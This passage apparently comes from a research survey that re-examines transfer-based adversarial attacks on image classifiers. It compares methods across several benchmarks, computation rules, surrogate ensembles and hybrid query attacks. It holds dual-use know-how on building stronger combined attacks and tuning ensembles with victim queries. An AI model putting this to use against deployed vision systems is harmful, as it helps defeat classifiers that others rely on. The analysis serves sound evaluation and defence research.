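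Shrinking gradients may be only part of the explanation. The MI update normalizes each gradient, so a uniformly smaller gradient should not slow the attack until numerical precision becomes a problem. The two losses' gradients also differ in direction, because cross-entropy lowers the logits of competing classes as well as raising the target's, while the logit loss only raises the target's. An experiment that equalized the gradient sizes would help separate the effects of size and direction.

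*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows how slowly the logit loss converges. The experiments used the 1,000 competition images, combined the loss with MI, TI and DI, and averaged five runs. These are the targeted transfer rates for two of the settings:

| Setting | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier transfer | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| Harder transfer | 3.1% | 8.6% | 10.9% |

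An attack stopped at 20 steps reaches less than half of its 300-step success rate in the easier setting and just over a quarter of it in the harder one.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues used 300 steps for targeted attacks, at least 15 times as many as in the short tests that Zhao, Liu and Larson criticized. They describe the logit attack as a 300-step method, which is probably the source of the number.

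Some attacks may not converge even after 300 steps. In their benchmark, the logit attack reaches its target on only 57.2% of images when tested on its own surrogate, while another targeted attack, Po+Trip, reaches 100%. The logit attack may need more steps or different settings, and an iteration curve would help tell which.

Running an attack for longer can also lower its success rate. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a targeted attack on six commercial models that process both images and text. The mean success rate was 69.5% at 100 steps, 85.5% at 300, 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the difference between 300 and 500 steps is only six successes out of 600.

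### Choosing a rule for equal computation

There are four common ways to set the number of steps and copies in a comparison. Each answers a different question.

| Rule | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | Which attack achieves more with the same number of updates? | Ignores extra copies and differences in convergence |
| Equal gradient evaluations | Which attack makes better use of the surrogate's gradients? | Ignores other computation |
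| Equal time | Which attack works best before a deadline? | Depends on hardware and code |
| Each attack at its own optimum | How well can each attack do with ample computation? | Requires a separate set of victims to find the optimum |

**Equal steps** is the simplest rule and makes new results easy to compare with old ones. It is reasonable when attacks do the same work per step and converge at similar speeds. This may be true of two one-copy attacks with slightly different momentum rules, but not of a one-copy attack and a 20-copy attack, which do different amounts of work per step.

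Giving the new attack and the baseline the same number of gradient evaluations is the best way to test whether a new idea adds anything beyond more gradients. The experimenter must still divide those evaluations between steps and copies. A budget of 200 allows 200 steps with one copy, 50 steps with four, or ten steps with 20. MI could be well past its peak at 200 steps, so the experimenter should try several divisions for the baseline and use the best one. The comparison for a new 20-copy attack should also include a version that keeps the copies and their alterations but replaces the new idea with plain averaging.

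A count of gradient evaluations treats all of them as equally expensive, even though a large surrogate takes longer than a small one. It also leaves out the cost of altering the images and of any preparation. LGV, for instance, trains the surrogate for ten extra epochs, which adds up to 7.7% to the original training cost. If preparation costs P and attacking each image costs c, the total for M images is

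C = P + M · c

Suppose a generator takes ten hours to train and then produces images almost instantly, while an iterative attack needs two seconds per image. The generator takes less total time only for more than 18,000 images. For the 1,000 images in a typical experiment, it would take 18 times as long as the iterative attack.

Suya and colleagues recommend giving each attack **equal time**. They argue that attackers care about how often they succeed with the time and resources they have, and have no reason to stop after a conventional number of steps. They first ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 for 100 steps, then gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images.

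With the same number of steps, an attack called MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which uses a different form of momentum. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same amount of time. With enough steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM.

Running time is hard to reproduce. A well-optimized implementation can run faster than a slow one even if the attack is no better. A graphics processor can also handle several copies at once, but each step has to wait for the previous one. Twenty copies may therefore take much less than 20 times as long as one, provided they fit in memory. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that both time and operation counts have limitations. A paper that uses time should also report the hardware, batch size and number of gradient evaluations.

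Comparing **each attack at its own optimum** avoids penalizing slow attacks by stopping them early or fast ones by running them too long. Zhao, Liu and Larson support running attacks to convergence because a realistic attacker would not accept an arbitrary limit on computation. Zhao and colleagues follow a version of this rule, setting the number of steps separately for momentum attacks and other iterative attacks, but they limit input transformations to five copies to balance strength and efficiency.

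The best number of steps is hard to find without using the victim. Suya and colleagues found that success on the local models reached 100% almost immediately, long before transfer stopped improving, and that the local loss was not a reliable guide either. As with other attack settings, the experimenter can choose the number of steps using separate images and separate victims, then keep it fixed for the final test.

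## Which published gains survived re-evaluation

Papers that propose an attack usually add a new idea to a basic attack and report how much the transfer rate rises. Later evaluators have repeated these comparisons with stronger basic attacks, more varied models and different budgets. Some of the ideas still help, some add almost nothing, and a few weaken the basic attack.

The table lists the outcomes. The "strong back-end" is the combined attack that Li and colleagues built for TA-Bench.

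| Attack | Main idea | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DI | Resize and pad the image at random | Held up |
| SGM | Take more of the gradient from skip connections | Held up |
| MoreBayesian | Sample many versions of a fine-tuned surrogate | Held up, with a smaller gain |
| SE, PNA | Change how the attack uses a transformer's layers or attention | Held up from most transformer surrogates |
| LGV | Attack models collected during extra training | Shrank |
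| NAA | Disrupt the inner features that contribute most to the prediction | Shrank to nothing on the strong back-end |
| FIA | Disrupt features that stay important when parts of the image are masked | Reversed on the strong back-end |
| VT, IR, TAIG | Three ways of correcting the gradient | No better than averaging as many gradients |
| AI-FGTM, AdaMSI-FGM | Adapt the step size during the attack | Little or no gain over MI |
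| RFA | Use an adversarially trained surrogate | Depends on the budget and the victim |
| DRA | Fine-tune the surrogate so that attacks push images away from normal data | Depends on the budget, victim and back-end |
| ILA++ | Enlarge a perturbation's effect on an inner layer | Depends on the budget |
| LinBP | Skip some non-linear functions when computing gradients | Depends on the surrogate |
| GAPF, CDA | Train a generator to produce perturbations | Depends on the budget, victims and competing attack |
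| MEF, OPS | Average gradients over many sampled points or altered images | Large gains, unknown cost |

### Building a stronger back-end

Li and colleagues noticed that researchers usually tested input transformations and momentum rules one at a time, although an attacker can use several together, so they searched over combinations. The transformations were DI, TI, SI and Admix, plus two techniques from other attacks, adding uniform noise to the image (UN) and dropping half of the perturbation's patches at random (DP). The update could start from the original image or a random point, and could use no momentum or one of the momentum rules MI, NI and PI. PI, a variant of NI, looks ahead using only the latest gradient.

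Of the combinations tested, UN, DP, DI, TI and PI together gave the lowest mean victim accuracy across all ten surrogates, 42.42%, compared with 91.58% for I-FGSM. Replacing PI with NI or MI gives 42.45% or 42.46%, so the choice of momentum rule hardly matters. The 49-point improvement needs no extra gradient evaluations, because the combined attack uses only one altered copy of the image per step and so computes 100 gradients, the same number as I-FGSM.

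Each part lowers victim accuracy much less on its own. Adding only MI to I-FGSM lowers it to 87.64%, only SI to 88.26%, and only UN to 89.32%.

However, adding more parts can weaken the attack. Adding SI to the winning combination raises mean victim accuracy to about 43%, and adding Admix raises it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the alterations become so strong that the image no longer resembles anything the surrogate saw in training.

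The effect of SI also varies between surrogates. Adding it to the winning combination weakens the attack when the surrogate is a ResNet-50, raising victim accuracy from 35.7% to 42.9%, but strengthens it when the surrogate is an EfficientNetV2-M, a newer convolutional network, lowering victim accuracy from 53.0% to 44.0%. The strong back-end is the best choice on average, but an attacker with only an EfficientNetV2-M would do better to add SI.

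### The same ideas on a weak and a strong back-end

Li and colleagues then added ideas from other attacks to both I-FGSM and the strong back-end. The table shows the victim models' mean accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Surrogates | Added idea | On I-FGSM | On the strong back-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| Mean of all ten | NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |
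| Mean of all ten | ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| Mean of all ten | FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| Mean of all ten | TAP | 91.25% | 51.54% |
| ResNet-50 only | None | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| ResNet-50 only | SGM | 72.56% | 31.97% |
| ResNet-50 only | LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% |
| ResNet-50 only | MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% |
| ResNet-50 only | RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| ResNet-50 only | DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% |

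NAA gains 19 points on I-FGSM, the most of any idea tested on all ten surrogates, but makes no difference on average on the strong back-end. FIA goes from a gain of 11.5 points on I-FGSM to a loss of 11.7 on the strong back-end. Among the attacks that modify the surrogate, RFA and DRA do far better than MoreBayesian on I-FGSM but far worse on the strong back-end.

Some gains may disappear because the ideas behind them duplicate what the back-end does. FIA, for instance, estimates which features matter by averaging gradients over randomly masked copies of the image, and the strong back-end already alters the image at every step. This overlap does not explain why FIA makes the attack worse. That result suggests that FIA's feature-based loss works less well than cross-entropy when the image varies this much.

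The averages also hide some gains. NAA still helps the strong back-end on several surrogates. It lowers victim accuracy from 58.6% to 54.7% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and from 46.6% to 41.3% with MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolutions nor attention. With ResNet-50 and VGG-19, it makes the attack slightly weaker.

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare between the two back-ends. I-FGSM fools the average victim on 8% of images and the strong back-end fools it on 58%, so a 4-point gain is a large relative improvement over I-FGSM but a small one over the strong back-end. This problem doesn't affect changes of sign, such as those for FIA and RFA.

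### Ideas that look weak on a weak back-end

Testing on I-FGSM can also make a useful method look ineffective. With DeiT-B, a vision transformer, as the surrogate, SE lowers victim accuracy by only about one point on I-FGSM, from 90.28% to 89.18%. On the strong back-end, it roughly halves victim accuracy, from 36.58% to 18.61%, the lowest figure in the study's main comparison. PNA shows a similar pattern on the same surrogate, lowering victim accuracy by 3 points on I-FGSM and 17 on the strong back-end.

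Whether SE helps still depends on the surrogate. It improves attacks that use the strong back-end when the surrogate is DeiT-B, BEiT-B or MLP-Mixer, but weakens them when the surrogate is ViT-B, raising victim accuracy from 32.74% to 35.93%. The same pattern appears on the 15 additional victims that Li and colleagues did not use for tuning. PNA improves attacks from all four transformers on the tuning victims, but slightly weakens those from ViT-B on the additional victims.

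LinBP's results vary even more. With ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, LinBP does slightly worse than plain I-FGSM on the weak back-end, but on the strong one it lowers victim accuracy from 33.64% to 18.81%. It is also the strongest attack in the study on the 15 further victims. With EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate, adding LinBP to the strong back-end makes the attack almost ineffective, raising victim accuracy from 52.98% to 90.10%. Large differences between surrogates are not surprising, because LinBP was developed for networks with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, and newer networks use other functions.

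SGM is the most consistent of the gradient-changing ideas. On the strong back-end, it improves transfer from all eight surrogates with the skip connections it needs, both on the 15 further victims and on the tuning victims at 16/255. Other evaluators also find gains. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, SGM averages 46.5%, compared with 38.3% for MI, the attack it builds on. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, SGM beats PGD on three of the four undefended victims and nearly matches it on DenseNet-121.

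### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarially trained surrogates may still be useful despite RFA's reversal. Li and colleagues ran four tests of the strong back-end with a ResNet-50 surrogate, alone and with RFA or DRA. The table shows the mean victim accuracy.

| Budget and victims | Strong back-end | With RFA | With DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, nine ordinary models | 35.70% | 43.00% | 51.10% |
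| 8/255, 15 further ordinary models | 52.38% | 62.08% | 68.80% |
| 16/255, nine ordinary models | 15.30% | 9.67% | 14.66% |
| 8/255, three adversarially trained models | 94.17% | 86.37% | 88.32% |

RFA weakens the attack against ordinary models at 8/255, but strengthens it at 16/255 and against adversarially trained models. Li and colleagues attribute the gain against adversarially trained models to the shared training method. Most papers test only at 16/255 and would miss the loss at 8/255.

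The surrogate's degree of robustness also matters. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of RFA, one with a slightly robust surrogate and one with a surrogate trained against perturbations of up to 8/255. With an attack budget of 8/255, the slightly robust version fools DenseNet-121 on 92.9% of images and the strongly robust one on only 22.7%. Zhao and colleagues explain that the second surrogate has learned to resist perturbations of that size, so it is of little use to the attack. At 16/255, the strongly robust version fools the vision transformer more often than the slightly robust one, on 73.3% of images compared with 63.1%.

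DRA also combines badly with the strong back-end. At 16/255, DRA on plain I-FGSM leaves a victim accuracy of 13.43%, lower than the strong back-end achieves either alone or with DRA. An attacker who already has a DRA surrogate therefore does better without the extra transformations. The reversal at 8/255 reflects this poor combination as well as DRA being weaker at that budget.

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues similarly find that FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA need larger budgets. They suggest the reason is that these attacks are designed to draw meaningful patterns on the image, whereas simpler attacks add irregular noise. Li and colleagues' results for DRA match this finding. The budget only partly explains the results for FIA, because adding FIA to the strong back-end still weakens the attack at 16/255, raising mean victim accuracy over ten surrogates from 22.73% to 36.55%. The dependence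 on budget is clearer for ILA++, which gains about 1 point at 8/255 and 4 points at 16/255.

### New attacks that trail old ones

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers many more recent attacks, all using a single ResNet-50 surrogate. It reports average success rates, so here a higher number means a stronger attack. The averages are over 13 models, including the surrogate itself.

VMI, which adds variance tuning to MI, averages 52.7%. Ten of the 21 gradient attacks that the benchmark lists after it score lower, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that some of the papers that introduced these attacks made unfair comparisons.

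VMI computes many gradients at each step, while AI-FGTM's update rule uses one, so VMI's higher score doesn't show that AI-FGTM's idea is bad. MI, a rule from 2017, is a fairer baseline because it also computes one gradient per step. It averages 38.3%. AI-FGTM scores slightly lower than MI, and AdaMSI-FGM scores only 1.6 points higher. On this evidence, neither meaningfully improves on MI.

Among the input transformations, the equivalent baseline is DEM, a multi-copy variant of DI that scores 68.1%. Of the fifteen transformations listed after it in the benchmark, seven score higher, seven score lower, and one has the same average. Three of the lower ones, ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock, score between 39.7% and 41.8%, so they add at most 3.5 points to the MI attack they run on, while plain DI adds 11.

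Progress on transfer is nevertheless real. The highest averages in each of four families are well above the older baselines:

| Family | Older attack | Average | Best attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient stabilization | VMI | 52.7% | MEF | 77.5% |
| Input transformation | DEM | 68.1% | OPS | 91.2% |
| Surrogate modification, ResNet-50 | SGM | 46.5% | DRA | 86.4% |
| Generators | CDA | 69.6% | GAPF | 75.1% |

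(Wang and colleagues call the two generators CDTP and LTP.)

MEF looks for perturbations whose neighbours also produce a high loss, on the theory that such flat regions are less specific to one model. It averages 68.4% on the ViT victim, compared with 31.9% for VMI. OPS applies random combinations of transformations and random perturbations, and it is the only input transformation that does well against most of the defended models. It reaches 88.9% against DiffPure, compared with 46.5% for the next-best transformation.

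The results tables don't report the computation per image for MEF or OPS. Both attacks combine gradients from several points or altered images at every step, so some of their lead over MI and DI must come from extra computation. Measuring how much would require comparing them with plain averaging over the same number of gradients, a test that VT, IR and TAIG failed. OPS has some independent support, since it also had the highest success rate at 4/255 in the July 2026 experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues. Its lead therefore does not depend entirely on large perturbations.

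### Targeted attacks

Models rarely misclassify a clean image as the attacker's target class, so low targeted success rates are easier to interpret. The table summarizes some targeted results from Wang and colleagues, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The means in this table exclude the surrogate. HGD is the denoiser that won the defense track of the 2017 competition. The other four defenses are an adversarially trained model, randomized smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote), NRP and DiffPure.

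| Attack | Mean of 7 undefended victims | HGD | Mean of 4 other defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 77.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| M3D | 61.9% | 80.2% | 1.5% |
| Everywhere | 54.0% | 56.3% | 0.6% |
| CFM | 47.6% | 54.2% | 0.4% |
| DeCoWA | 25.9% | 27.5% | 0.1% |
| OPS | 23.7% | 70.0% | 42.4% |
| Logit | 14.6% | 32.6% | less than 0.1% |
| BFA | 3.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

Most attacks almost never reach the chosen label on the four defenses other than HGD, even when they succeed on more than half of the undefended victims. HGD, which removes noise from the image before an ordinary classifier sees it, offers much less protection. L2T does better against HGD than against the average undefended model.

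In Wang and colleagues' results, the five transformations designed for untargeted attacks average 31.9% over all 13 models, while the four designed for targeted attacks average 20.7%. This contradicts their statement that the targeted designs generally do better. They single out Everywhere, a targeted method that attacks many small regions of the image at once, but L2T, an untargeted method that learns which transformations to combine at each step, beats it on all seven undefended victim models.

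A good untargeted score is a poor predictor of targeted success. BFA, a feature-level attack, has an average success rate of 71.6% untargeted but only 4.3% targeted. The gap is probably because feature-level attacks of this kind move an image away from its original class but not towards any particular new one.

Unusually, OPS reaches its target more often against the adversarially trained model (45.2% of images) than against the undefended VGG-16 (19.7%) and ViT (13.0%). OPS may add coarse features of the target class that defended models respond to more than undefended ones do. An error in the evaluation could also produce this pattern, so a second group should repeat the test before anyone treats OPS as a working targeted attack on defended models.

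### Why generators win in one benchmark and lose in another

Zhao and colleagues conclude that generators transfer best overall, but Li and colleagues find that their strong back-end beats every generator. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, the strong back-end lowers mean victim accuracy to 31.14%, compared with 52.91% for GAPF, the best generator in TA-Bench.

Part of the difference comes from the victims. These are mean victim accuracies by type, calculated from the TA-Bench results:

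| Victims | GAPF | Strong back-end |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B | 53.5% | 30.8% |
| Four vision transformers | 81.2% | 45.8% |

GAPF nearly matches the back-end on the older convolutional networks and is slightly ahead on VGG-19, but it falls far behind on transformers. Three of the four undefended victim models in the study by Zhao and colleagues are older convolutional networks, and this selection favours generators.

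The perturbation budget also matters, since the generator ranking comes from 16/255 and TA-Bench mainly uses 8/255. At the smaller budget, the two benchmarks agree much better than their headline conclusions suggest. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their test at 8/255, GAPF still led on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, but on the vision transformer it fell to 22.9%, behind FIA (26.2%), NAA (28.4%) and the slightly robust version of RFA (41.6%). CDA, which had led on the transformer at 16/255, did even worse than GAPF there.

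Another difference is that Zhao and colleagues compared the generators with attacks that each use one main technique, whereas the strong back-end combines five. GAPF leaves an accuracy of 58.0% over the nine TA-Bench victims other than ResNet-50. It beats NAA, FIA, SGM and MoreBayesian when they run on I-FGSM from ResNet-50, but RFA and DRA do better. Generators are strong as single techniques, but attackers can combine other techniques with each other and can't easily add a momentum rule or an input transformation to a finished generator.

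### Disagreements over DI, TI and FIA

DI leads its category in the study by Zhao and colleagues, where every transformation gets the same number of copies. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DI averages 49.6% and trails Admix at 56.6%, because Admix averages over several copies there and DI uses one.

Evaluators use the name TI for two procedures, so a reader who sees it in a table needs to know which one it means. Zhao and colleagues shift the image by up to two pixels before computing the gradient. Wang and colleagues use a faster approximation that blurs the gradient instead of shifting the image. Shifting the image raises PGD's success rate on DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 96.9%, but its rate against DiffPure only from 13.1% to 16.1%. Blurring the gradient lowers MI's rates on most undefended victims but raises its rate against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%. Li and colleagues chose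 real shifts for TA-Bench because they work better than the approximation.

The abbreviation PI is even more confusing because it refers to two unrelated attacks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it stands for a patch-wise attack that spreads excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels. In TA-Bench and the study by Zhao and colleagues, it stands for a momentum rule.

The largest unexplained disagreement concerns FIA. Both groups used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255:

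| Attack and victim | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MI on Inception-v3 | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| FIA on Inception-v3 | 88.4% | 40.2% |
| MI on a vision transformer | 31.4% | 14.5% |
| FIA on a vision transformer | 61.8% | 12.6% |

Even MI's results differ by about 17 or 18 points between the two studies, though both run it for ten steps. The cause must lie outside the attack, for example in the models' weights or the images. FIA's lead over MI still needs explaining, since it is more than 30 points on both victims in one study and 3 points or less in the other.

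Zhao and colleagues ran FIA for 50 steps and chose the inner layer that worked best in their tests, while Wang and colleagues used 10 steps. TA-Bench's results, with 100 steps and a tuned layer, are closer to those of Zhao and colleagues. Adding FIA to I-FGSM from ResNet-50 at 16/255 lowers mean victim accuracy from 76.99% to 44.43%. Ten steps may be too few for FIA. Comparing its images after 10 and 50 steps in a single codebase would test this.

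### Where BlackboxBench agrees

Zheng and colleagues provide a fourth set of rankings, mostly from a ResNet-50 surrogate. They support several of the outcomes above:

- MoreBayesian, which they call the Bayesian attack, is the best targeted attack. It is also the best surrogate modification in three of their four settings, which combine targeted or untargeted attacks with L∞ or L2 budgets. Wang and colleagues also rank it first among the untargeted attacks in their ensemble table, so it does well in three benchmarks that use different back-ends and victims.
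- DI still beats some of the attacks that came after it.
- DRA is the best surrogate modification for untargeted L∞ attacks, as it is among those with a ResNet-50 surrogate in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.
- PGN, which looks for flat regions as MEF does, leads the gradient attacks under L∞ budgets. It comes second to MEF in the newer benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

Under an L2 budget, VT becomes the best untargeted gradient attack and NI the best targeted one. A claim that one attack is "state of the art" therefore needs to specify the norm as well as the budget.

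NAA's results are less consistent across benchmarks. It is the best feature-level attack in BlackboxBench and on the weak back-end in TA-Bench, but in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues it is only slightly better than MI and far behind BFA. SIA, which applies a different transformation to each block of the image, has the highest untargeted success rate in BlackboxBench. Wang and colleagues report a rate of 71.1% for SIA, which is higher than DEM's but lower than those of five other transformations.

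These differences are unlikely to come from the choice of images. Zheng and colleagues repeated their evaluation on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

Zheng and colleagues also tested 98 pairs made from 15 attacks. Most pairs were stronger than either attack alone, and pairs that included SIA averaged 75.1%. SIA worked less well with attacks that fine-tune the surrogate, such as LGV and MoreBayesian. Zheng and colleagues suspect that heavily transformed images are too unfamiliar to the fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for why SI and Admix fail on the strong back-end. Neither group has tested its explanation.

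Zhao and colleagues added DI or MI to attacks from other categories and report that the order within each category stayed largely the same. The TA-Bench results directly conflict with this. There the order changes a good deal, with FIA well ahead of TAP on I-FGSM but slightly behind it on the strong back-end. This is probably because Zhao and colleagues added only one technique, whereas the strong back-end combines five, after which a new method may have very little left to improve.

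### What an attack's designers could object to

Re-evaluators can make an attack look weaker than it is by choosing the wrong settings, such as the inner layer it uses. Li and colleagues tuned this layer separately for each surrogate and back-end. For FIA on ResNet-50, the best choice was the second of four stages with I-FGSM and the last stage with the strong back-end. On ViT-B, the best choice moved from layer 2 to layer 12. Zhao and colleagues found that the last stage of ResNet-50 was much worse than the earlier ones, which is consistent with the I-FGSM result but would be bad advice for the strong back-end. An evaluator who kept the layer recommended in the original paper could make FIA or NAA fail because of that choice alone.

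FIA's reversal is fairly strong evidence against it, because Li and colleagues tuned the layer. They left the back-end's settings at their defaults, so the comparison if anything favoured FIA. The evidence against RFA and DRA is weaker, because they used the original researchers' published surrogates and did not train new ones to suit the strong back-end or the smaller budget.

Comparing attacks at equal computation can be unfair to some of them. SI and Admix were designed to average gradients over several copies of the input, but Li and colleagues picked one copy at random at each step to keep computation equal. They also drew only one model per step for LGV and MoreBayesian. These choices are reasonable for finding which idea makes the best use of 100 gradients, but they don't reproduce SI or Admix as published, so the comparison arguably didn't test those methods.

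Zhao and colleagues test only an attack's core technique, which shows what the new idea contributes by itself. This can understate an attack whose parts depend on each other. Testing with the strong back-end can also understate an attack that works best alone, as DRA does at 16/255.

A re-evaluator can answer most of these objections by first reproducing the original paper's result with its own settings, then changing the back-end, victims, budget and number of steps one at a time. If the original figure can't be reproduced, the problem may be in the new code. Once it has been reproduced, any change that makes the gain disappear shows what the gain depended on.

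## Attacks that use several surrogates or a few queries

An attacker with several surrogates can compute one adversarial image against all of them, since a perturbation that fools several models may also fool the victim. An attacker who can send the victim a few queries can use its outputs to improve the attack. Both approaches can raise the success rate considerably, but much of the gain can come from the extra surrogates or queries rather than from the method. The success rate of such an attack is hard to interpret without knowing which surrogates were used, how similar they are to the victim, and how many queries were made.

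### Three ways to combine surrogates

According to Wang and colleagues, the first ensemble attack averaged the surrogates' probabilities, and Dong and colleagues later added versions that average logits or losses. For an untargeted attack on K surrogates with equal weights, let p_k be the probability that surrogate k gives the true class. The attack then raises one of these losses:

- Averaged probabilities: J = −log((1/K) · Σ p_k)
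- Averaged losses: J = (1/K) · Σ (−log p_k)
- Averaged logits: the cross-entropy loss computed from the mean of the K sets of logits

The choice determines which surrogate influences the attack most. Suppose surrogate A still gives the true class a probability of 0.9, while B is already fooled and gives it 0.01. The table shows how fast the combined loss rises as each surrogate's true-class logit falls.

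| What the attack averages | Surrogate A, not yet fooled | Surrogate B, already fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| Losses | 0.050 | 0.495 |
| Logits | Same as B | Same as A |

Averaging probabilities puts about nine times as much pressure on A as on B, while averaging losses puts about ten times as much on B, where the attack has already succeeded. Averaging logits weights them equally, although a model whose logits are on a larger scale will have more influence. "Equal weights" therefore describes three different attacks, and a paper needs to specify whether it averages probabilities, losses or logits.

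### Does clever weighting beat plain averaging?

Wang and colleagues compare eight ensemble attacks. Their published average includes the four surrogates, which the caption lists as ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The last three columns below are new averages, calculated from the published rates with the surrogates left out.

| Attack | Published average, 13 models | 4 vision transformers | 5 defended models | All 9 non-surrogates |
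|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.8% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 55.3% | 48.7% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| MBA (MoreBayesian) | 74.1% | 71.0% | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 44.6% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| Ghost | 43.9% | 24.7% | 34.5% | 30.1% |

SVRE corrects the average gradient using the differences between the surrogates' gradients. AdaEA adjusts each surrogate's weight during the attack, and SMER sets the weights by reinforcement learning. CWA searches for flat regions of the loss where the surrogates' optima lie close together.

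Wang and colleagues write that "simple equal-weight averaging is suboptimal" and cite these four attacks as better, but their table doesn't support this. Three of the four score below equal-weight averaging, whether or not the surrogates are included in the mean score. The fourth, AdaEA, leads by 0.4 points on the non-surrogates, a difference of 37 errors in 9,000 trials, and is slightly behind on the transformers.

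MBA is the only attack in the table that clearly beats plain averaging, and it relies on many sampled versions of a surrogate rather than on clever weights. This is weak evidence that a better supply of surrogates helps more than better weighting.

The methods may not all have used the same surrogates. Ghost, which creates variants of a network by applying dropout and altering its skip connections, fools ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images but VGG-16 on 77.4%, MobileNet-v2 on 70.6% and Inception-v3 on 51.6%. The last three look like transfer rates from ResNet-50 alone, rather than white-box rates on surrogates. LGV may also have had a single base network, since it fools Inception-v3 on only 80.6% of images, and so may MBA, which normally starts from one model. The nine remaining victims are unseen models either way. But if all three methods had one architecture and plain averaging had four, the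 low scores of Ghost and LGV are little evidence of how good those methods are, and MBA's lead is more impressive than it looks.

One of the nine unseen models, the purifier NRP, may not be truly unseen, because one of the surrogates is probably the classifier behind it. Plain averaging succeeds against NRP on 93.8% of images, compared with 58.5% for MI from ResNet-50 alone. CWA reaches 96.0% on NRP, though it does badly on most of the unseen models. Leaving NRP out lowers the average success rate to 47.0% for plain averaging and 36.6% for CWA, so CWA falls a little further behind.

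*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which introduced CWA, instead reports that the method improves transfer in both image classification and object detection. The benchmark's ten steps may have been too few for CWA, which fools its own ResNet-50 surrogate on only 87.1% of images, compared with 99.4% for plain averaging. Running CWA for more steps would test this.

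### How many surrogates, and which ones

In this benchmark, the number of surrogates matters far more than how they are weighted. MI averages 27.7% on the same nine victims when computed on ResNet-50 alone, and 52.2% when run on four surrogates with plain averaging. Using four surrogates also takes four times as many gradient evaluations, because an attack with K surrogates, T steps and N copies per step uses K · T · N of them. An attacker can also use extra gradient evaluations on a single surrogate. DEM, the multi-copy variant of DI, reaches 56.9% on these nine models from ResNet-50 alone.

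Surrogates can be hard to count when an attack uses different models at different steps. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) selects a few diverse models from a large pool at each step, so the attack uses many models in total while the computation per step stays fixed. Choosing 4 of 20 models at each step gave 8.5% higher transferability than existing attacks with the same amount of computation. A paper should report both numbers, because the first determines the computation per step and the second is how many models the attacker must have.

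*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Models Training* (2025) raises a similar problem. It replaces the ensemble with checkpoints, copies of one model saved during its training, so the surrogates have different weights but share one architecture and one training run. The paper reports better transfer than ordinary ensembles achieve. The method suits specialized datasets, for which an attacker may find few pretrained models to download.

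Transferability also depends on how well the surrogate pool matches the victim. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024), which introduced SMER, separates three cases: convolutional surrogates against a convolutional victim, convolutional surrogates against a transformer, and a mixed ensemble. It finds that existing methods do well in the first case and much worse in the other two. These methods try to make the surrogates' perturbations agree, and the paper suggests that this sacrifices each model's individual contribution.

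A pool of surrogates can closely resemble the victims even when no model appears in both. Suya and colleagues test transfer by attacking an ensemble of DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Their undefended victims are DenseNet-201, Inception-v3, ResNet-101 and VGG-19, so each has a close relative among the surrogates. This probably helps explain why almost all their untargeted attacks on these victims succeed nearly 100% of the time at 16/255. Against an adversarially trained victim, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differ by about 30 points. An experimenter can measure how much the relatives contribute by rerunning the attack for each victim with its relative removed from the pool.

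### Using the victim's answers

Hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries. Suya and colleagues describe two main types. The first uses surrogates to give a query attack a better starting image or better search directions. The second uses the victim model's outputs to improve the surrogates, by retraining them or finding better ensemble weights.

*TransferBench* writes the ensemble version as two nested problems. In the inner one, the attacker fixes the surrogates' weights w and computes an image offline:

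x′(w) = the image within the budget that maximizes Σ w_k · J_k(x′, y)

In the outer loop, the attacker submits x′(w) to the victim, observes the output, and adjusts w to raise the victim's loss. The weights typically start equal. If the image fails, the attacker shifts weight from one surrogate to another, computes a new image and submits that. With 20 surrogates, the attacker has only 20 numbers to adjust, compared with 150,528 colour values when searching the image directly, so such attacks may succeed within a few queries.

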